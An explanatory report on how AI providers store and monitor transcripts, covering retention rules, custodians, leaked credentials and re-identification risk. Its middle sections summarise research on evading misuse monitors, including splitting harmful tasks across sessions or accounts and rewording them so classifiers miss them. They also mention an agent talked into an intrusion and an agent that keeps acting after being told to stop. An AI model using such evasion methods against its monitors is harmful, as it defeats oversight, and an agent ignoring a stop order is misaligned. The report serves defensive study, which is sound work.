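# Stored AI Transcripts as a Security Risk: Safety Monitoring, Leaks and Data Minimisation

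## What an oversight log contains and who holds it

Companies that run large AI models record what people type into them and what the models write back. These records help the companies catch people who misuse the models, reconstruct incidents and answer to auditors. A transcript is the full record of one interaction. It includes the user's prompts, the model's answers, its tool calls (instructions the model gives to open a file or run a program, for example), their results, and the model's written reasoning if the company stores it. An oversight log is any store of transcripts, or of data derived from them, kept to detect, investigate or audit harmful use or behaviour.

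Such a store is also a target, because it brings together passwords, medical details and dangerous model output that would otherwise be scattered across thousands of organisations. A thief may copy it, an employee may read more of it than the job requires, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Most proposals for lowering the risk have the company keep less text, delete it sooner or leave it with someone else, but each of these can make misuse harder to detect or investigate. Much depends on the custodian, meaning whoever holds the log and controls access to it. One conversation often has several custodians, each with its own copy and deletion date.

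### What a transcript records

A web server's log holds roughly one line per request, giving the time, network address, page, status code and number of bytes sent. Cloud companies' audit logs are similar but more detailed. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, they help a customer answer "Who did what, where, and when?" An entry might show that an employee's account called a model at two in the afternoon, but it would not include the employee's question or the model's answer.

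A transcript holds the user's question and the model's answer. If the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task over many steps by calling tools, the transcript also holds the text it reads along the way. Someone may type a single sentence asking a coding agent to repair a failing program, and the agent may then read source files, test results and error messages. Anthropic lists file contents, command output and pasted text among the things that its coding agent, Claude Code, writes to disk. If an agent reads a .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and keys, or runs a command that prints a credential, the transcript will contain that secret even if the user never typed or saw it.

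The later comparisons use an imaginary case with invented figures. A developer at a hospital asks a coding agent to repair a script that imports patient records. The transcript has 40,000 characters, numbered from zero, and three stretches of it are sensitive. Each stretch is given below as a pair of offsets. It includes the character at the first offset and excludes the one at the second, so its length is the difference between the two offsets.

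| Offsets | Length | Content | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,040 to 12,080 | 40 | A randomly generated cloud key | The agent opened a configuration file |
| 20,500 to 20,509 | 9 | A patient's identity number, all digits | A test command printed a patient record |
| 31,000 to 33,400 | 2,400 | A hazardous passage | The model wrote it |

The passage in the last row is a hazardous completion, a model output that could help a reader cause serious harm. The three passages total 2,449 characters, about 6% of the text. The rest is ordinary code and conversation.

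In this example, the provider (the company that runs the model) stores one million transcripts a day. An automated classifier or a person flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day, as possibly harmful. Each transcript is scheduled for deletion after a retention window of 30 days, so the provider holds 30 million transcripts at any moment, of which 29.97 million are unflagged.

### Kinds of record

The word "logs" covers several kinds of data that companies store separately and delete on different schedules. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two kinds for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI uses abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its rules and limit harmful use. These logs may contain prompts and responses, along with data derived from them, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature must store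 to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the user can resume later. OpenAI keeps the contents of its Conversations feature until the customer deletes them.

People confuse the two stores because both can hold the same words. In the hospital case, each could hold all 40,000 characters, including the cloud key. But emptying one does not affect the other. OpenAI offers approved customers a setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs (apart from rare cases involving images and files) but doesn't change application state. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers models from many companies, a developer can set an option named "store" to false and might assume that this deletes the response. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the customer can then no longer retrieve the response, but that for some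 models AWS may still hold the text for safety review.

Classifier outputs are much smaller. A classifier is an automated system that reads a transcript and returns a verdict, such as a category of harm and a score. Providers keep the verdict as a separate record with its own retention period. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat, the company may keep the scores for up to seven years and the text for up to two, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* A safety signal is a category and a severity sent without the text that triggered them. For the hospital transcript, a signal might replace 40,000 characters with a couple of dozen. An investigator who received it would learn that the model had probably produced something dangerous, but could not check whether it had.

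Account metadata covers who the customer is, how much they used the service and what it cost. OpenAI calls this "system data" and defines it as data without customer content. Claude Code also reports delays, reliability and patterns of use to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, those reports exclude code and file paths. None of the three sensitive stretches should appear in such records, but the records would still show when the hospital's developer was working.

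The line between content and metadata is less clear than the definitions suggest. Customers can supply a schema, a template that fixes which fields the model's answer must have, and OpenAI counts schemas as system data. A careless developer could therefore put a patient's name into a record assumed to be harmless. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells customers to keep patient details out of schemas, because Anthropic caches schemas separately from messages, without the protections it gives to health information in prompts.

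Finally, access records show who has read the log. Anthropic calls its most capable models "covered models" and keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers whose data it normally doesn't store. By default, none of its staff can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for instance after content is flagged. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises to record every such access in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers cannot suppress. Microsoft also requires its reviewers to work from secured computers, retrieve individual requests by ID and get a manager's approval. An access record can expose an employee who reads too much, but it is weaker against an intruder who copies the underlying storage, because that bypasses the system reviewers use.

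### What zero data retention means

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them, with stated exceptions. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. Anthropic promises, in almost the same words, not to store them "at rest" after returning the response. Both companies grant the term only to customers they approve, and in 2026 it became contentious for the most capable models.

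The "zero" in ZDR applies only to the provider's copy of the text of the exchange, and only for features that the contract covers. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep text that the classifiers flag or that the law requires it to hold. ZDR does not cover features that need storage to work. ZDR customers can still use batch processing, in which they submit many requests at once and collect the answers later, but Anthropic treats this as the customer's choice to step outside ZDR and stores the data for 29 days.

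The ZDR term binds only the provider. An agent may send text to an outside tool, such as a search service or a company database, and the tool's operator applies its own retention rules. If the hospital had a ZDR contract, the provider would not normally keep the 40,000 characters, but the developer's laptop could still hold all of them.

### Who the custodians are

The provider is the obvious holder of the log, and it may keep more than one copy. When a Claude Code user sends a report with the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps another copy for up to six months. Before the survey upload, software removes keys and tokens that match known patterns, but it leaves source code and file contents unchanged. In the hospital case, it might remove the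 cloud key if the key has a recognisable form, but it would not remove the patient's number. For consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, but if users allow training on their chats, it may store them in de-identified form for up to five years.

Many organisations use a model through a cloud company instead, and who holds the log then depends more on the contract than on the model. When Amazon's customers use Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. When they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS is the processor, and it stores and reviews the text itself without passing it to Anthropic. On Microsoft's Foundry service, the processor depends on the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models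 there and does not share customers' prompts and answers with OpenAI, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude.

The companies' accounts do not always agree. For covered models on Google's cloud, Anthropic writes that the retained data stays in Google's environment. Google Cloud writes that customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Perhaps one page is out of date, or "stays" may refer only to where the copy is stored. A hospital's lawyer listing every party with access to patient data could not tell from these two pages whether to include Anthropic.

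Customers can also hold logs by saving their own prompts and answers. Providers have begun to design monitoring around storage that the customer owns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, for example, describes activity data kept in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. A customer may also send records of model activity to a monitoring supplier, a firm that collects such data from many systems and displays it on one screen. Once Anthropic delivers such an export, the supplier holds it under its own retention and access rules.

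Claude Code also saves transcripts unencrypted on the user's own computer, and Anthropic acknowledges that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found 379 megabytes of them on one machine. He called the automatic deletion after 30 days a "nasty default" and explained how to postpone it for 274 years. People who use agents every day have their own reasons to keep transcripts, and a provider's deletion schedule does not apply to those copies.

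The main defaults, as the companies documented them in 2026, are these:

| Custodian and service | Record | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, API | Prompts and answers | Deletion within 30 days |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents (agents that Anthropic hosts) | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, Compliance API (records for an organisation's administrators) | Transcripts of sessions on users' machines | 6 years |
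| AWS, Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after a flag | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, other makers' "Advanced AI" models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| User's computer, Claude Code | Unencrypted transcripts | 30 days |

Retention rules can differ between models on the same service. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable 5, it keeps all traffic. At the flag rate in the hospital example, AWS would store 1,000 transcripts a day under the first rule and a million under the second.

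AI companies also keep oversight logs of their own AI use. OpenAI runs coding agents inside the company, and some of them can reach internal systems and inspect the code behind its safeguards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. According to AINews, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months, or well over 100,000 a day. Training runs can produce even more transcripts, because a model in training attempts huge numbers of tasks and writes out its work on each. These internal stores may contain the lab's own source code and credentials, and no outside customer has a contract that could require the lab to delete them.

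## Why detecting misuse is said to require stored transcripts

The main reason AI companies give for keeping transcripts is that some misuse becomes visible only when they look at many interactions together. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some serious misuse by people, and some misbehaviour by agents, is invisible in any single interaction.
2. Finding it requires comparing interactions across time and across accounts.
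3. The comparison needs the text of the interactions, and data derived from the text will not do.
4. The provider must hold that text.

Each premise requires more than the one above it. A company could accept that comparison is necessary but keep only a table of scores, or accept that the text is necessary but leave it on its customers' servers.

### Three harmless requests

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

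In a hypothetical case, one account sends three requests over nine days. On Monday the user asks for a summary of a published flaw in a program that a hospital uses. On Thursday the user asks how the hospital's staff connect to its network from home, and on the following Tuesday the user asks what activity security software usually records. A system administrator or a student might ask any of these questions, so a classifier that checks each conversation separately would probably pass all three, even though together they cover a target, a way in and the chance of being noticed.

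Asking all three questions still does not show that an account belongs to an intruder. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask about software flaws in a given month. Ten belong to intruders, who go on to ask the other two questions. Another 500 belong to security staff, who ask all three as part of their job. If the provider flags everyone who asks about flaws, 10 flags in 10,000 are right, or 0.1%. If it flags only accounts that ask all three questions, 10 in 510 are right, or about 2%. Comparing an account's requests therefore makes each flag about twenty times more likely to be right, but 98% of the flagged accounts are still innocent. To separate the intruders from the staff, the provider needs more information, such as the exact wording of the requests or who owns the account.

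### Misuse that no single interaction reveals

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. It also names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. In its later announcement, Anthropic adds stolen credentials, since a thief using a bank clerk's account might send nothing objectionable but still behave quite unlike the clerk. OpenAI lists people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

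OpenAI also mentions an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. In that case, though, the user's instruction and the agent's later actions may well be in the same conversation, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation as it happens could catch the agent without stored transcripts.

Threat reports from 2025 describe real campaigns that attackers had split into small pieces. In one that Anthropic disclosed that November, an AI agent carried out 80 to 90% of a multi-stage intrusion after the attackers had convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing, according to Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover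 letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the provider had to reason over many users' histories to counter them. Both cases are good evidence that attackers spread their work out, but weaker evidence that providers need to store transcripts, because neither paper establishes which records exposed the campaigns or whether a provider with less text would have missed them.

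In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They put two harmful tasks to nine models in three ways: as one prompt, as successive messages in one conversation, and as separate sessions with no shared history. An attempt counted as a success if the outputs together supplied at least half the items on a checklist. Over 1,080 attempts, the success rate was 18.7% for single prompts, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. The effect varied a good deal between models, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

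Those figures concern the models' own refusals. Brown and colleagues tested a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering a forbidden question, but only 0.60 on the fragments of a split-up task. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, the figures rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

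Still, real-time classifiers may catch enough misuse without stored transcripts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into several steps, typically seven. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations (AUC 0.904), while one that read everything up to that point caught 95.6% (AUC 0.960). The improvement came entirely from context within one conversation, which a provider can process while the conversation is running and then delete.

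This is a serious objection, but the benchmark is easier for monitors than real traffic would be. One model wrote all the conversations, and no attack spanned more than one of them. The permitted false-alarm rate is also very high. A provider handling a million harmless conversations a day could have up to 100,000 false alarms at that rate.

Live monitors can stop a theft before the data is gone, which is too late to do by searching last week's transcripts. But their timing is poor. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor's first flag did so in about half the split-up attacks, and most of the badly timed flags came before the agent had done anything harmful.

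### Comparing interactions across time and accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI have both concluded that judging interactions one at a time is not enough, according to Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that he wrote that anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days.

Isak and Dressman's tests support the case for storing transcripts to detect misuse. They built 336 scenarios from their attack sessions and from real ChatGPT conversations, and ran several detectors on them. One detector judged each session separately. 96.2% of its flags were right, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Another picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together. It caught 72.0% of the attacks, and 94.5% of its flags were right.

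Brown and colleagues got a smaller gain with a similar method. They kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history of 10 to 400. When Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, judged the saved prompts together, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained Llama-Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the monitor can use the extra context. False alarms rose for every classifier they tested when attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

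All these experiments depend on the provider knowing which sessions belong to the same person. An attacker can hide this by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that groups requests from all users by meaning and evaluates each group. It caught more of the attacks spread over many accounts than a standard monitor did, and added little delay for most users.

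Grouping requests by meaning has a limit. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a record of requests cannot by itself show who combines the answers, so a provider needs independent evidence that the accounts are linked. A perfect archive would contain the same text whether three strangers sent the three requests about the hospital or one intruder sent them from three accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses as better ways to link accounts. A provider can keep these without keeping anyone's prompts, and they may be more useful against an attacker with many accounts than another month of transcripts.

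### Whether the comparison needs the text

The simplest alternative to storing transcripts is a running risk score: the provider scores each session, updates the account's score and deletes the transcript. Isak and Dressman argue against this because a fragment that looks harmless may matter only once the user obtains something else weeks later. For example, suppose the three hospital requests each score 2 out of 10 and the account's other 27 sessions score 0. The average is 0.2, too low to raise concern. Adding the scores instead would preserve the total of 6, but a busy, honest user could reach the same total over a few months.

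Yet Isak and Dressman's own system, Magnet, does not need to keep the text either. Experts first list the components that various attacks require. After each session, a model reads the answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then merges the lists from all of a user's sessions, counting a component as present if any session supplied it. If the list had one entry for each of the three hospital topics, the sessions would produce (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which merge into (1,1,1). The 27 ordinary sessions would add only zeros. Magnet flags a user who has collected a set share of any one attack's components.

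Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. That is only slightly better than the detector that saved 20 messages, and 336 scenarios are too few to conclude much from the difference. The result still shows that a detector can compare sessions without keeping a permanent copy of the conversation.

Keeping more text can even make detection worse. Azarafrooz tested 26 attacks spread over many sessions, together with harmless cases, 14 of which he designed to look suspicious. He then had one model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the attacks so that each session would look innocent. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged both versions in three ways:

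| What the model read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 14 suspicious-looking harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full log of user messages | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The full logs fitted comfortably within the model's input limit, so the model had all the evidence. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious messages counted for little among many ordinary ones. The model caught five reworded attacks only when it read the full log, and six only when it read session by session. The experiment is small, and the rewording was aimed at the session-by-session judge. Even so, a provider that stores every transcript and gives them all to a model at once should not expect to catch all misuse.

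The 50 selected messages are still text, though far less of it. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that related texts get similar numbers. The system uses no account data. In a dataset of 3.62 million requests, it caught over 76% of the harmful projects and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a million harmless requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 2,000 false alarms.

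Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, but that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. He considers such a system entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying its alerts.

Two arguments for keeping the text still hold despite this evidence. One is that stored text can help detect attacks that nobody has foreseen. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. If analysts learn of a new method in the third week of the month, they can search the stored transcripts from the first week for signs of it. They cannot do this if the provider has deleted the text, and a list compiled in the first week will not include the new method.

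The other reason concerns false alarms. The ten intruders and the 500 security staff in the earlier example all get the same score, (1,1,1), and a person who reads their requests has a better chance of telling them apart. Such a reader could also correct many of the mistakes that automated monitors make. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step, so that no harm followed. The monitors were supposed to judge the agent's actions, but with most of the models tested they still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations.

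### Whether the provider must hold the text

Anthropic came closest to claiming that detecting misuse requires stored transcripts in the summer of 2026, when it required 30-day storage for its covered models. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could damage the business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks". Anthropic probably believed this, since it accepted the risk to its business, but that doesn't show that the rule was necessary. For Amazon Bedrock customers, the text stayed with AWS rather than going to Anthropic. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it, in favour of a system that lets customers hold the text themselves.

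OpenAI had rejected the premise in August 2026, when it announced a system in which automated software examines related interactions and OpenAI receives only a safety signal. Under that system, its staff cannot read the text even after a flag.

There is a reasonable case for letting the provider hold the text. An attacker may use accounts at several organisations, and if each organisation keeps its own transcripts, nobody can compare them. The customer may also be the culprit, in which case the person with the most reason to destroy the evidence holds it. Safety signals could reveal part of an attack spread across organisations, for example if five customers trigger the same unusual category in one afternoon, but not if the activity at each organisation is too slight to trigger anything.

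However, stored text helps only if a person or a program reads it. Even under the 30-day rule, Anthropic had software review the text first. Software can do the same review on a customer's server if it has access to the text there. The provider mainly loses the ability to have its own staff investigate what the software flags. Before Anthropic changed course, Gogia described its disagreement with OpenAI in these terms, saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert.

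Both companies accept that some misuse is visible only across several interactions and that someone must compare them. Both also monitor the text itself, at least while the software is analysing it, although the research on lists and embeddings suggests that they could discard much of it afterwards. They now agree that a business customer may keep the text, but they differ over who acts on a flag. OpenAI uses flags to decide whether to take action against the customer. Anthropic sends them to the customer's staff and does not require its own employees to review them. Neither arrangement covers consumer accounts, where the provider still holds the conversations.

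## Secrets and personal data in stored transcripts

Anyone who stores transcripts also stores the secrets and personal data in them. A secret is a password, key, token or other credential that gives access to a system. Personal data is information about an identifiable person. The hospital transcript contains a cloud key and a patient's identity number, neither of which the developer typed.

### How secrets enter a transcript

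An agent's transcript includes whatever its commands print, because the model needs that output to choose the next step. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an agent's session logs in which a debugging step used ps, a command that lists running programs together with the text that started each one. For one program, that text included a key to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The software then sent the key to the model provider on later turns as part of the conversation. A scanner that looks for lines of the form "api_key=" could easily miss the key, because it was in the middle of a longer command.

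Error messages can have the same effect. A program that fails to reach its database may print the connection string it tried, which can include a username and password. Skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, can also expose access tokens. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Workspace skill that printed its tokens in full. Developers often print such values while testing and forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's software adds printed output to the transcript.

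Chen and colleagues ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials and confirmed leaks in 520 of the 17,022 they had sampled. The leak was deliberate in 83 of these. In the rest, printed output accounted for 73.5% of the problems and affected 352 skills, or 2.1% of the sample. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a much lower rate on another marketplace, ClawHub. An automated search found 433 skills with signs of a credential near a print command, but only 22 printed a real secret, about 0.05% of the collection. The paper calls this a lower bound. Chen and colleagues' method may explain part of the gap, because running the skills also exposes secrets that appear only at run time.

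Users also paste secrets into transcripts. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) examined logs from CAI, an agent framework for security testing, in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*. Users pasted configuration files and captured web requests that contained login tokens, and agents fetched web pages that contained other people's keys. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions. A secret in the prompt could reach the model provider, the framework's own log and any other monitoring system connected to the framework. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes.

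Copies of the same key may not look alike. Willison publishes some of his Claude Code transcripts and worried that they might reveal his keys, so he wrote a program to check them first. As he explains in *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026), it also searches for altered forms of each key, because log formats add backslashes and other escape characters.

### What can be revoked

The hospital can cancel its cloud key and issue a new one, which makes the 40 characters in the transcript useless to a thief. It cannot replace a patient's diagnosis, and changing an identity number would not change whose record it was. Other details fall in between. Xia and Park separate secrets from what they call structural bindings, such as file paths, server names and email addresses. These do not grant access to anything, but they can reveal sensitive information, as when a file name combines the word "layoff" with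 an employee's name. The company can rename the file, but a thief who has read the old name still knows about the layoff.

Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the credentials the company confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but this one comes from retesting the same keys. Deleting a leaked key does not revoke it. Chen and colleagues found that after 107 skill projects removed keys from their code, the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

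*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a lower figure from a survey of public configuration files for MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools. Of the 24,008 secrets in those files, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. This is compatible with GitGuardian's figure, because GitGuardian retested only keys that had once worked. But agents rely heavily on long-lived credentials. The same paper cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers in which 53% used fixed keys or personal access tokens. A fixed key from a transcript may therefore still work long after the provider has deleted the transcript.

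### How often transcripts contain them

The older evidence comes from public collections of chats. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) summarises research that found email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations in several of them. The best known, WildChat, holds ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched the 82,843 WildChat conversations that contain code. Text patterns for secrets matched 1,380 of them. A classifier removed likely placeholders, such as "insert_your_key", leaving 209, and the researchers confirmed 111 by hand. Only 8% of the conversations first matched contained confirmed secrets, so a study that only counts pattern matches may greatly overstate the problem.

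Mayoral-Vilches also searched sessions from March 2025 to May 2026 using text patterns and filtered out placeholders. Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied personal data in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, and had a language model label each message. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on another group of ChatGPT users.

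| Study | Sample | What it contained | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 82,843 conversations with code | A real API secret | 0.13% of conversations |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 230,935 security-agent sessions | A credential in a prompt | 0.46% of sessions |
| Mayoral-Vilches | The same sessions | Internal server names or similar | 0.76% of sessions |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million user messages | Any personal information | 34.5% of messages |
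| Zaman and Garimella | The same messages | Physical or mental health | 1.8% of messages |
| Zaman and Garimella | The same messages | Personal identifiers | 0.7% of messages |
| Zaman and Garimella | The same messages | Account credentials | 0.6% of messages |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | ChatGPT conversations | Any personal data | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | The same conversations | Health information | 11.7% of turns |

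Even at these low rates, a large archive would contain many credentials. The imaginary provider holds 30 million transcripts at any moment. About 40,000 of them would contain a secret at a rate of 0.13%, and about 138,000 at 0.46%. The number of different keys would be lower, because the same key can appear in several conversations. The 84 WildChat conversations in which users had supplied the secret contained only 34 different keys.

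The two health figures differ by a factor of six, probably largely because the researchers counted differently. Zaman and Garimella gave each message a single label, so a message about a sick parent might count under family. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the rates for the five most common categories add up to far more than the 22% of turns with any personal data, so one turn must often count in several categories. None of these samples represents all users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, and Mayoral-Vilches studied people who break into computer systems, often as their job.

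These studies mostly measure what people typed, so they provide little evidence about the output of agents' commands. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions. People who publish agent sessions evidently expect to find secrets in them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, was scanned for API keys, login tokens and database addresses before release. The true credential rate could be well above half a percent for coding agents that routinely read configuration files, but nobody seems to have published it.

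### Why removing names does not make a transcript anonymous

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or patient number, identifies one person on its own. A quasi-identifier is a fact that many people share but that can identify someone when combined with other facts. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that about 87% of people in the United States have a unique combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth.

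Conversations are full of quasi-identifiers, details that can identify a person when combined. Suppose 400 people in a city write software for hospitals. One in ten works on importing patient records, and one in twenty has just come back from parental leave. If the two facts are independent, only 400 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 2 people fit both. A developer who mentions both to a coding agent has nearly identified themselves, but software that removes names, addresses and numbers would leave both remarks in the transcript.

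A user's writing style, choice of topics or circumstances can also reveal things the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 of their donors. They removed every message in which a user openly stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to guess each person's age group, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the model finds (1 is perfect).

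| Trait | Model's F1 | F1 from always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The country result is less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names or only counted them. The model also relied on stereotypes. It classified nearly half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed no user over 45 in the right age group. Even a wrong guess can harm someone if an advertiser or investigator acts on it.

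### Experiments in re-identification

Identifying a person is harder than guessing their country. Several researchers have tried to do it using the same 1,250 interviews, in which professionals discussed their use of AI. Anthropic anonymised the interviews and published them in December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used an ordinary language model with web search on 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific research projects. The model linked six of the interviews to published work.

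In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the task of identifying the person behind a text into three steps. A model extracts identifying details from the text, searches for people who match them, and then compares the best candidates to remove false matches. According to Wen and Li, this method identified nine of 33 scientists in the interviews. Lermen and colleagues also used it on pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts, and report that their agent could do what would take a human investigator hours.

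Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their work under their own names. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews, which also covered creative and other workers, they confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is probably an undercount, since they had no list of the real names and could count only the matches they confirmed.

To avoid that problem, they built a test with known answers. They picked 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages, and had a model invent an interview with each person based on those pages. They then removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Three models did so in 15 to 28% of cases without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

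The models' confidence ratings also helped to show which answers were right. For the six strongest set-ups, 89 to 97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were correct. A thief doesn't need to identify everyone in a stolen archive. Software can search all of it and keep only the high-confidence answers, producing a short, fairly reliable list of names.

Common defences helped only partly. Wen and Li masked named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in a sample of transcripts that models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the transcripts. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate. Instructing the model to respect privacy cut it from 75.1% to 21.6%, but a thief would leave that instruction out.

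The 3.4% figure from real interviews is a better guide to an ordinary user's risk than the 47% figure. Everyone in the 47% test had a public web page, and the invented interviews drew on those pages. Many stored transcripts, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, contain little about anyone. However, the real interviews were about people's work, and a long chat history may reveal much more.

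### The aggregation argument

According to the aggregation argument, many harmless records can together reveal what none of them reveals alone. Zaman and Garimella apply this to chat histories, arguing that a single request for help with a program may look innocent, but months of requests from one account add up to a portrait of the user. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a version within a single session, in which someone who can see the data an agent sends to several tools combines it into a profile of the user.

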